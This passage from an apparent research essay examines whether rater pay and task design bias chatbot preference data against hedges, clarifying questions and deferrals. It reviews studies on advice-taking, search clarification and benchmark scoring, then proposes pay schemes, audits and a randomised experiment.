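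People also act on uncertain advice. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, ran 12 more studies with 17,615 participants. Participants made their own forecast and then saw someone else's. Some saw only a best guess, such as 45 points, while others also saw a range, such as a 75 per cent chance of 30 to 60 points. In 11 of the 12 studies, the range made people more inclined to follow the advice, though the difference was not always significant.

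The two lines of research are consistent if people dislike answers too vague to use and speakers who sound ignorant, but don't particularly mind uncertainty itself. A range of 50 to 300 is too vague to use. A 57 per cent chance is about as much as anyone can know about a baseball game, and the advisor states it without apology. In the 2023 studies, people received the range in addition to a best guess, so they didn't have to give up one to get the other.

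It probably also matters whether an expert could know the answer. In a talk on the credibility of forecasts, Rude (2023) predicts that people will trust a narrow figure more for facts that someone could know, and a wide range more for chance events. Most factual questions that people put to chatbots are more like asking the size of the United Nations, which someone could know, than the result of a ball game, which is partly chance. A chatbot that gives a range may therefore just seem not to have looked up the answer.

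If this is right, the wording of a hedge could matter as much as the doubt behind it. "I'm not sure, but I think it's the last Sunday in October" uses nearly the phrase that people marked down. "The last Sunday in October in Britain, a week later in the United States" addresses the same uncertainty without expressing doubt. Zhou and colleagues found a small penalty for hedging phrases in preference data, which may therefore be partly a penalty for sounding unsure.

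Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers see moderately confident advisors as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation leaves little doubt. Preference data could therefore depend on who the raters are as well as how the developer pays them.

Most of Gaertig and Simmons's participants were paid workers on Mechanical Turk, so these studies can't show how unpaid people differ from raters. But the participants earned more for accurate predictions, which gave them a reason many raters lack to care about the truth. Gaertig and Simmons also note, from earlier work, that people tend to prefer an overconfident advisor to a realistic one when they can't easily find out who was right. Raters can almost never find out easily, but a user in Chicago who sets the clock back a week early finds out by getting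 to work an hour late.

### What people do with a hedge

Zhou and colleagues tested whether people use hedges, rather than whether they like them. Participants played a trivia game with a chatbot called Marvin that helped them name the capitals of obscure countries. In the first version, they saw only the opening of Marvin's reply, such as "I think it's", and chose either to rely on the answer or to look it up later. They relied on the answer nearly 90 per cent of the time when the opening was emphatic, and just as often when it was plain. When it was a hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90 per cent of the time.

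In a second version, new participants saw the whole reply and learned after each of 50 rounds whether they had chosen well. Marvin was emphatic when its answer was right and hedged when it was wrong. At first, participants relied on 94 per cent of the emphatic answers and 7 per cent of the hedged ones. After about 20 rounds, the figures were 99 per cent and nearly 1 per cent.

Players earned a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing for looking it up. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so a player who relied on all of them would end near 0, while one who followed the hedges perfectly would score 25. A rater who compares two replies to a single question doesn't see this benefit. The reply without a hedge is better when both give the right capital, and it still looks better when both give the same wrong capital and the rater can't tell.

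In another version, Marvin confidently gave five wrong answers among the first 20, and participants relied on them 73 per cent of the time. In later rounds, when Marvin's wording was reliable again, they made the right choice in only 86 per cent of cases. When Marvin hedged on five right answers, participants did worse at first but later chose correctly in 98 per cent of cases. Users seem to regain trust in a chatbot sooner after needless hedging than after overconfidence. This gives them a reason to want hedges, but no single comparison would reveal it.

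The exact percentages call for some caution because each version had only 25 participants, all paid and all in the United States. The researchers also removed the lowest-scoring fifth to exclude people who weren't trying, which makes the rest look more skilful than a typical group of users.

Users like deferrals less. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), people were most satisfied with genuine answers, less with invented ones and least with refusals. When refusals were rare, explaining them raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on the study's scale, but average satisfaction across all replies was still slightly lower than among people who never received a refusal. So a rater who prefers a made-up date to "I don't have this year's dates" may be choosing as many users would, at least until those users learn that the date is made up.

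*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that people reacted worst to direct refusals and least badly to replies that complied in part. It studied refusals made for safety, but Anthropic's favourite reply about the flight to Atlanta softens a deferral in a similar way by including a rough price.

### When people welcome a question

The largest body of evidence on real users comes from web search. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (Zamani, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) studied a panel that Bing placed above some search results. The panel contained a clarifying question and up to five clickable answers. The logs covered 74.6 million showings of the panel to people doing their own searches, who were not paid to judge it.

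Specific questions, such as "Who are you shopping for?", drew far more clicks than general ones, such as "What would you like to know about…?" The gap between the best and worst wordings reached 500 per cent. People who typed a full question were 64 per cent more likely to use the panel than people who typed keywords, which is encouraging for chatbots.

People used the panel about half as often when their query had several meanings as when it had one meaning with several aspects. Zamani and colleagues suggest this is because one meaning often dominates and the top results already cover it. This is consistent with the rule that a chatbot should answer without asking when most users share a reading. In one exception, Bing asked which version of Windows people were looking for, and "Windows 10" got over ten times as many clicks as any other version, perhaps because people noticed only then that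 they had left it out.

Dissatisfaction, measured by signs such as quickly rewording the search, was 16.6 per cent lower in sessions where people used the panel than across Bing overall. Zamani and colleagues warn that this isn't a fair comparison, because Bing showed the panel for only some queries. People also chose whether to click on it, which could skew the comparison further. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) points out that a web searcher can skip the question and go straight to the results, which may be impossible with a voice-only system. A chatbot user is in much the same position when the reply contains only a question.

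In controlled studies, whether clarifying questions help users depends on the quality of the questions. *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023) found that good questions improved people's searches and their satisfaction, while poor and even middling ones did harm. In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues then gave 89 people search tasks with questions of mixed quality. For someone planning a holiday in Bellevue, Washington, a good question was "Which Bellevue are you interested in?", while a poor one asked what they wanted to know about Bellevue Hospital in New York. Showing only the good questions led to better results, happier users and shorter sessions than showing all of them. A good question could also partly offset the harm from an earlier bad one.

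In chat, people whom Zheng and colleagues asked two questions were more satisfied than people who were asked nothing. They also accepted 76 per cent of the recommendations that met every stated requirement, compared with 61 per cent in the other group. But the conditions favoured asking questions. The researchers kept only the best 18 of 54 questions that a model wrote, and each offered two options, so answering took little effort.

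Users like being asked a question if it is specific and easy to answer and they can see why it matters, so they don't have a fixed preference for immediate answers. Poor questions therefore explain the 53 to 47 result in Anthropic's data better than a general dislike of being asked.

### Volunteers and arena visitors

If payment causes the preference, unpaid raters should show less of it. OpenAssistant's volunteers are one possible comparison. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 people helped produce 161,443 messages in 35 languages, with 461,292 quality ratings. The project's reward model, which gave hedges low scores, was trained on four other datasets, so its scores aren't evidence of the volunteers' preferences. OpenAssistant's data are public, but nobody seems to have measured how the volunteers rated clarifying questions.

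Visitors to Chatbot Arena are also unpaid, and their penalty for uncertainty can be roughly compared with that of paid raters. It was −0.05 on Findeis and colleagues' measure of strength. Movva and colleagues found a 14-point penalty among Anthropic's paid raters, which is about −0.03 on the same scale because it applied to 23 per cent of pairs. This suggests that unpaid people penalise uncertainty in a reply at least as much as paid raters do.

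The comparison is too loose to be conclusive. Movva and colleagues held length constant but Findeis and colleagues did not, so part of the visitors' penalty may reflect a preference for long replies. The feature in Anthropic's data also included dodging the question. For length itself, MultiPref's paid non-experts showed a stronger preference than the visitors did.

The two groups also differed in many ways besides pay. Arena visitors wrote their own requests and know the missing details, such as which country they live in, while paid raters often have to guess what a stranger meant. Arena visitors may also be testing the chatbots with puzzles they already know the answer to, in which case a clarifying question only delays the test. The groups judged different chatbots, whose questions differed in quality. OpenAssistant's volunteers followed a guide that favoured clarifying questions, so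 if they turned out to reward questions more, the instructions could explain it just as well as the lack of pay.

Unpaid work isn't necessarily slow, either. The Planet Hunters volunteers were slower than the paid workers, but they had chosen a hobby that calls for patience. Someone who visits a website to compare two chatbots may be in more of a hurry than a paid rater.

### Example answers, AI judges and benchmarks

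Chatbots could also have picked up the habit before preference training, when developers train them on example answers, many of which people wrote. People tend to write more precise answers than their knowledge supports. In the 1997 study, Yaniv and Foster asked 43 people for ranges that they were 95 per cent sure contained the true value, such as the height of Mount Everest, but only 43 per cent of the ranges did. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people who knew little often gave a more precise answer than their own confidence justified, and that a "don't know" option could let them avoid doing so. A worker hired to write example answers may feel that the client isn't paying for "I don't know".

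Some evidence counts against this explanation, at least for hedges. Zhou and colleagues compared three related GPT-3 models: one with no further training, one trained on examples, and one also trained on human feedback. When asked for expressions of certainty or doubt, the first two produced more hedges than emphatic phrases, and the third did the reverse. The change therefore appeared after the training on examples, though the comparison covers only one family of old models. Examples can also encourage questions, as five of Anthropic's 14 sample dialogues did.

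AI judges offer a stronger test of whether the preference for immediate answers depends on working conditions. The AI judges behind UltraFeedback and in Zhang and colleagues' study both tended to favour other replies over questions. A language model doesn't get tired and isn't paid, so working conditions can't directly explain its choices. But it judges one reply at a time and can't see where a question would lead any better than a person can.

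Benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, may discourage deferrals even more plainly. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a deferral scores 0 and a wrong answer loses k points. A model that has probability p of being right gains by answering when

p > k / (1 + k)

Marvin's game set k at 1, so an answer was worth relying on only if it was more likely right than wrong. Many benchmarks set k at 0, which makes any guess worth making. If two models can each answer 25 of 50 questions, and one bluffs on the rest while the other defers, both score 25. If the second model is slightly too cautious and also defers on five questions it would have got right, it scores 20 and looks worse than the one that bluffs.

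Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, so how much it appears to have improved depends on the scoring. Its score would rise on a benchmark that counted only right answers, but Anthropic's net score barely moved. Benchmarks affect a chatbot only if its developer trains it on similar tasks or uses the scores to choose between versions, but competition between companies gives developers a good reason to do both.

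### Where the explanations disagree

If pay and task design cause the bias, the same raters judging the same replies should more often choose ones that ask a question, hedge or defer when they earn nothing by hurrying or can see the next turn. The other explanations make different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Users share the raters' taste | Unpaid users choose the immediate answer as often as raters do, even after seeing both conversations to the end |
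| The questions were poor | Raters prefer a specific, well-timed question without any change in pay or screen |
| Example answers taught the habit | The chatbot seldom asks or hedges even before preference training |
| AI judges taught it | Chatbots trained without human raters have the same habit, and new instructions for the judge change it |
| Benchmarks taught it | Chatbots bluff most on questions that have an answer key, and a penalty for wrong answers brings deferrals back |

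These predictions are harder to tell apart in practice than in the table. A developer may train an AI judge on human labels, and the judge could then reproduce a bias toward immediate answers that began with hurried raters. A chatbot trained entirely on that judge's ratings would have the same bias, and human raters would appear to have played no part in it.

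## How can preference data be collected so that a good question can win?

Developers can change how they collect labels without knowing what causes any bias toward immediate answers. Several changes are cheap, and some would help under more than one explanation of the bias. Nobody seems to have tested any of them on choices between an answer and a clarifying question, so most of the evidence comes from other labelling tasks and from opinion surveys.

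### Hourly pay with time for checking

OpenAI paid raters by the hour, regardless of how many comparisons they completed, for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) and *WebGPT* (2021). A WebGPT comparison took about ten minutes on average. At $15 an hour, a ten-minute label costs $2.50 and a three-minute label costs 75 cents.

These projects produced two of the four datasets in which Zhou and colleagues counted hedges, so some of the small penalty they found for hedging may come from raters on hourly pay. Someone could split that count by dataset in an afternoon. The tasks differ too much for the split to isolate the effect of pay, but if the hourly raters marked down hedges as much as the others did, piece rates could not fully explain the penalty.

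A developer can also keep paying by the batch but set the price according to how long the batch should take. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) describes an example in which annotators received $6.25 for 40 tweets. The batch was meant to take at most 15 minutes, which comes to $25 an hour, and one aim was to reduce the pressure to finish quickly. This protects careful annotators from very low pay, but as with any piece rate, those who work faster still earn more per hour.

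*Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of annotation practice, recommends basing hourly rates on observed completion times, paying more for complex items, and avoiding excessive time caps. Observed times are a safer basis than reported ones because workers tend to overestimate their working time by 38 per cent, according to research cited in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023). But times observed under a piece rate would be too short because workers are already rushing, so a developer should measure them in a trial with hourly pay and no target.

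It's less clear that better pay alone would improve the labels. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* describes earlier research as divided on whether pay above the minimum wage improves responses. How the developer uses the money may matter more. In OpenAI's summary project, taking the most common label from three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 per cent, a modest gain for three times as many labels. The researchers agreed with one another on 65 to 80 per cent of comparisons, depending on difficulty, but on about 95 per cent of those they had discussed. Discussion can also spread a shared habit, so the higher agreement doesn't prove better judgement. Still, paying raters to discuss some of the hard requests might be a better use of money than paying for a third vote on every easy one.

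### An option for raters who can't tell

A rater may think that two replies are equally good, or may be unable to judge them because the right choice depends on something the user left out. A single "tie" button records both cases the same way. A separate "cannot judge" button, with a box for what is missing, would distinguish them. A note such as "depends which country they're in" would also be useful for training a chatbot to ask questions.

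The pay scheme affects how raters use the "cannot judge" button. If pressing it pays the same $1 as a label, it is the fastest way to earn money, and if it pays nothing, raters will guess. Hourly pay largely avoids both problems, unless the rater also has a quota to meet.

Survey researchers have argued for decades about whether such options help. Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality*, analysed nine experiments from three household surveys. People with less education were the most likely to choose the option. It reduced the number of usable answers without improving their quality, which suggests that it encouraged people who had opinions to stop thinking. Similarly, a rater might press "cannot judge" after two seconds when ten more would have been enough to notice the missing country.

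Those interviews took place in person or by telephone around 1990. Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, repeated the test online with 4,810 Americans and eight policy questions. People who could choose "don't know" gave no opinion 15 per cent of the time, and 38.5 per cent of the time on whether to keep the estate tax. People without that option could still skip a question, but did so only 10 times in 19,240. If raters behave like these respondents, a guide that merely permits skipping will catch few of the cases in which they have no view. (Raters with a time target may skip much more, as the American survey of data workers found.)

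Leaving out the "don't know" option changed the overall balance of opinion by only about 1 point on average, which could be due to chance. The effect was larger among people who knew little about politics. On the estate tax, they split almost evenly when they had to choose, but when they could say "don't know", only 39 per cent of those who gave an opinion wanted to keep the tax. On three of the eight questions, however, forcing a choice did not push this group toward an even split. Elkjær and Wlezien suggest that people without an opinion may sometimes base their answer on whatever consideration is most prominent. For a rater, that could be the date on the screen. Forced guesses would then favour the immediate answer, and letting raters opt out would remove some of those guesses.

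An opt-out can also create a majority for the immediate answer. In the earlier example, 100 raters were evenly split between the answer and the question, but most of the 35 who were unsure leaned towards the question, so dropping them gave the answer 62 per cent. If all 35 press "tie" instead, and the developer counts a tie as half a win for each reply, the answer still gets 57.5 per cent. Asking everyone which way they lean, and how sure they are, recovers the even split. It is therefore probably better to record a lean and a confidence rating every time, and to let raters mark "cannot judge" in addition to these but not in place of them.

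### Paying people to admit they don't know

Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, try to solve the problem of the easy dollar by putting a price on skipping. Their rule applies to a few gold questions hidden in the work. The developer chooses a confidence threshold T. Pay starts at a base amount, and each gold question then changes it:

- A correct answer multiplies the pay by 1/T.
- A skip leaves it unchanged.
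- A wrong answer cuts it to zero.

Answering multiplies a rater's expected pay by p/T, where p is the probability that the rater is right. Answering therefore raises expected pay only when the rater's confidence, p, exceeds the threshold, T. The rater can't tell which questions are gold, so the same reasoning applies to all of them.

In Shah and Zhou's example, T is one half. The reward starts at 10 cents and doubles with each correct answer to three gold questions, up to 80 cents. That threshold would be useless for a choice between two options, because even a guess has a 50 per cent chance of being right. If T is 0.75 instead, the reward has to start at 80 × 0.75³, or 33.75 cents, to keep the maximum at 80 cents. If a rater is 90 per cent sure of one gold question, 80 per cent sure of another and 60 per cent sure of the last, their expected pay is as follows.

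| Questions the rater answers | Expected pay |
|---|---|
| None | 33.8 cents |
| The one they are 90% sure of | 40.5 cents |
| The ones they are 90% and 80% sure of | 43.2 cents |
| All three | 34.6 cents |

The rater does best by skipping the question they are 60 per cent sure of.

Losing everything for one mistake seems harsh, but Shah and Zhou prove that no gentler rule meets their two requirements. One is that raters should earn most by answering exactly when their confidence is above T. The other is that someone who gets every attempted gold question wrong should receive the minimum. A rater whose confidence is exactly T must be indifferent between answering and skipping, so

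T × (pay if right) + (1 − T) × (pay if wrong) = pay if skipped

Suppose the minimum is zero, and a rater has got one gold question wrong and skipped the others. By the second requirement, the right-hand side is zero. Pay can't be negative, so both amounts on the left must also be zero, and the rater still earns nothing after answering another question correctly. Repeating the argument shows that one error always reduces the reward to zero. A rater who answers three gold questions, each with 90 per cent confidence, would lose it 27 per cent of the time. In their experiments, Shah and Zhou therefore paid everyone a small fixed sum and applied the rule only to a bonus.

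The rule deters random clicking well. A rater who guesses at random on three two-option gold questions can expect to earn 10 cents of a possible 80, compared with 40 if the developer paid for each correct answer separately. The rule is weaker against a rater who skips every question, who would earn 33.75 cents in the example for no work. With ten gold questions and the same maximum, that rater would earn 4.5 cents. The payment for skipping everything can't be zero, because a rater who knows nothing would then have no reason to skip rather than guess.

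Shah and Zhou compared three payment rules on Mechanical Turk: this skipping rule, a version with several confidence levels, and ordinary pay per correct answer. Workers completed 945 tasks involving images, text and speech. Under the first two rules, they made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted, at a similar or lower cost. Majority votes were also usually more accurate with the skipping rule, often with half the errors or fewer. Shah and Zhou call the experiments preliminary because workers had little time to understand the rules or look for ways to exploit them.

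The obstacle is that every question in those tasks had a known correct answer. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that raters legitimately differ in preference data, so no comparison has a true label. If the developer uses the majority's choice as the answer key, the rule rewards conformity, as other payments for agreement do. A rater who thinks there's a 70 per cent chance that the key favours the immediate answer will skip if T is 0.75 and choose that answer if T is 0.6, whichever reply they prefer.

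The rule could still work for parts of the job that have a correct answer, such as checking whether a date is right for Chicago. It could also work for comparisons in which users have already finished both conversations. Their final choice could serve as the answer key, though one user's choice is a noisy guide to what others would want.

### Checking raters against one another

Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, propose a way to pay raters without an answer key. The idea is that a better reply should also be more likely to beat a third one. Suppose one rater compares the clarifying question about the clocks with the immediate answer. Two other raters judge a third reply, which covers Britain and the United States, one comparing it with the question and the other with the immediate answer. If the first rater picks the question, they earn a bonus when the two-country reply beats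 the immediate answer and pay a penalty when it beats the question. If they pick the immediate answer, the bonus and penalty are reversed. Under the paper's assumptions, raters earn at least as much by all reporting honestly as by all following any other strategy.

The scheme assumes that raters have no reason beforehand to expect either reply to win. That assumption fails if raters are known to dislike questions. If 70 per cent of raters prefer the two-country reply to the immediate answer, and 80 per cent prefer it to the question, the first rater earns more on average by picking the immediate answer, whichever reply they prefer. The scheme can also require up to six times as many comparisons, because each pair needs suitable partners. It guards against careless reporting, but it would not remove a bias that all raters share.

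*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a cheaper way to check unpaid users' judgments. The method shows them replies from two models, one known to be better, and gives more weight to users who tend to prefer the better model. But if that model rarely asks questions, a user who prefers a good question from the weaker one will look careless.

### Judging the request separately

A rater who has to pick a reply may never consider whether the request was complete, so a developer can add a field that asks. Raters for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, scored each reply from 1 to 7 and filled in several other labels before ranking the replies. One more field would fit easily on such a screen. If it took 20 seconds to fill in, it would cost about 8 cents at $15 an hour.

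Raters should fill in the field before they see the replies, because a reply such as "On the last Sunday in October" suggests a British reading to anyone who hadn't thought of one. Asking raters what they think the user means might also work better than asking whether the request is ambiguous, because people told to look for ambiguity may find it everywhere, as the models in Su and Cardie's test did. If each rater writes down a reading, differences between the readings reveal the ambiguity. When 60 per cent of people read a request one way and 40 per cent another, five raters would all give the same reading only 9 per cent of the time. Raters from the same country might agree only because they share a background, so raters' backgrounds should match those of the chatbot's users.

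These answers wouldn't change which reply a rater prefers unless writing them makes the rater reconsider. The developer could use them to compare how often questions win on requests that raters read differently and on requests that they all read the same way. A low win rate isn't a concern when raters agree on what the request means, but when they disagree, it would be a reason to collect double-turn labels for those requests instead of paying for an extra exchange on every item.

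### Including requests that call for a question or a deferral

None of this helps if the dataset contains hardly any incomplete requests. The most natural source of such requests is logs of real conversations in which a user had to correct the chatbot's first guess. If the logs are too few or too private, a developer can remove a detail from a complete request, as Laban and colleagues did with their instructions.

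Keeping both the incomplete and the complete version of a request is useful because a reward model trained on both can learn what makes a question useful. For example, "When do the clocks go back?" and "When do the clocks go back in London?" can have the same two replies, "On the last Sunday in October" and "Which country are you in?" The question is reasonable for the first request but silly for the second. A reward model trained only on incomplete requests might learn to reward questions everywhere. The chatbot trained with CollabLLM asked needless questions, which shows that this is a real risk.

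For deferrals, the developer needs requests that the chatbot can't answer but a rater can check, such as questions about events after the chatbot's training ended. These requests are expensive because someone has to find the correct answers.

### Auditing a dataset that already exists

A developer can test old labels for a bias against hedges by adapting Fein and colleagues' test of reward models for use with human raters. An auditor takes requests with known answers, collects right and wrong replies, and writes two versions of each reply that are identical except that one includes the words "I'm not sure, but I think". New raters, working on the same terms as the original ones, choose between the versions.

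The auditor then has to separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose one group of raters chooses the hedged version 30 per cent of the time when the answer is right and 60 per cent of the time when it is wrong. They are doing what a user would want, marking down mainly the needless hedges. If half the answers are right, they choose the hedged version 45 per cent of the time overall. A second group that chooses it 45 per cent of the time in both cases produces the same total but ignores whether the hedge is useful. Zhou and colleagues' count of hedges can't distinguish the two groups. A developer who responded to the total by rewarding all hedges would make the first group's labels worse.

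Raters who don't know the correct answer can't base their ratings on whether a response is right, so the auditor should also run the test with the correct answer on the screen. If raters prefer the hedge to a wrong answer only when they can see the correct one, the problem is that they can't check answers, not that they dislike hedges. More time or better tools might solve it.

An audit that uses only the original labels would be cheaper, but it needs a large dataset. If 5 per cent of replies contain a hedge, independently of one another, about 9,500 of 100,000 pairs contain exactly one hedged reply. If the two replies give the same checkable answer in a tenth of those, 950 pairs remain. If half of these pairs give the right answer and half a wrong one, the win rate for each half would have a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. Unlike the rewritten pairs, these pairs would still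 contain replies that differ in length and style.

For clarifying questions, the auditor can keep the replies the same and change the request, as in the London example. Raters who recognise a useful question will choose it more often when the request leaves out the city. If a reward model trained on the labels fails the same tests, the developer may be able to correct it without replacing the data, though researchers have shown this only for hedges.

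### The missing experiment

Whether working conditions cause a tilt is a question that an ordinary randomised experiment could answer. The researchers would vary three things:

- pay, by the item or by the hour
- time, with a two-minute limit or none
- the screen, with only the next reply or with both conversations carried through to the end

Combining these gives eight groups of raters, who all judge the same replies.

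Researchers first need to know what users want. They could recruit people with real requests, have each person privately write down what they meant, and take them through two conversations, one that starts with an immediate answer and one that starts with a clarifying question. Each user then says which conversation they would choose. The order should be random, because someone who gets the answer in the first conversation may find the second one pointless. Researchers can then measure each rater group's bias toward immediate answers by comparing its choices with the users' choices.

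Most of the requests should be ones where users ended up preferring the question, with some where they preferred the answer. If hourly pay makes raters choose the question more often in both cases, it has increased their preference for questions without improving their judgment.

The pay schemes need the same average hourly earnings, or researchers couldn't separate the effect of how raters are paid from the effect of how much. Raters should learn their pay terms only after accepting the job because, as Hettiachchi and colleagues note, pay can affect who chooses to do a task as well as how they do it. The researchers should publish coded rater identities and working times, since Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that preference datasets usually lack measures of time on task and workload.

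Suppose that raters choose the question 45 per cent of the time under one condition and 50 per cent under another. This difference would matter in training, since in the earlier calculation a 45 per cent share removed most of a model's questions, while an even split would leave them unchanged. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, each condition needs

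(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.45 × 0.55 + 0.50 × 0.50) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560 comparisons

That number assumes every comparison is independent, but a rater who dislikes questions will reject them repeatedly. If each rater judges 20 items and the correlation between one rater's choices is 0.05, the number of comparisons needed grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95, to about 3,040 from 152 raters.

The experiment needs about 6,080 comparisons in total, rather than 3,040 for each of the eight groups, because researchers can use the same raters to measure all three effects. They can compare the four groups on hourly pay with the four on piece rates to measure the effect of pay, then regroup the raters to measure the effects of time and the screen. This takes 304 raters, or 38 a group. If each rater also made ten comparisons on requests for which users preferred the answer, researchers could detect a change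 of about 6 points on those requests. At $15 an hour and five minutes a comparison, paying the raters for both sets would cost about $11,400. Taking users through both conversations for 400 requests would add $8,000 at Wu and colleagues' rate of $10 a conversation.

These 6,000 comparisons would be too few to show whether one condition changes the effect of another. For example, a time limit might matter only to raters on hourly pay, because those on piece rates already hurry. Detecting a 5-point difference between the limit's effects under the two pay schemes would take about four times as many comparisons, or 24,000.
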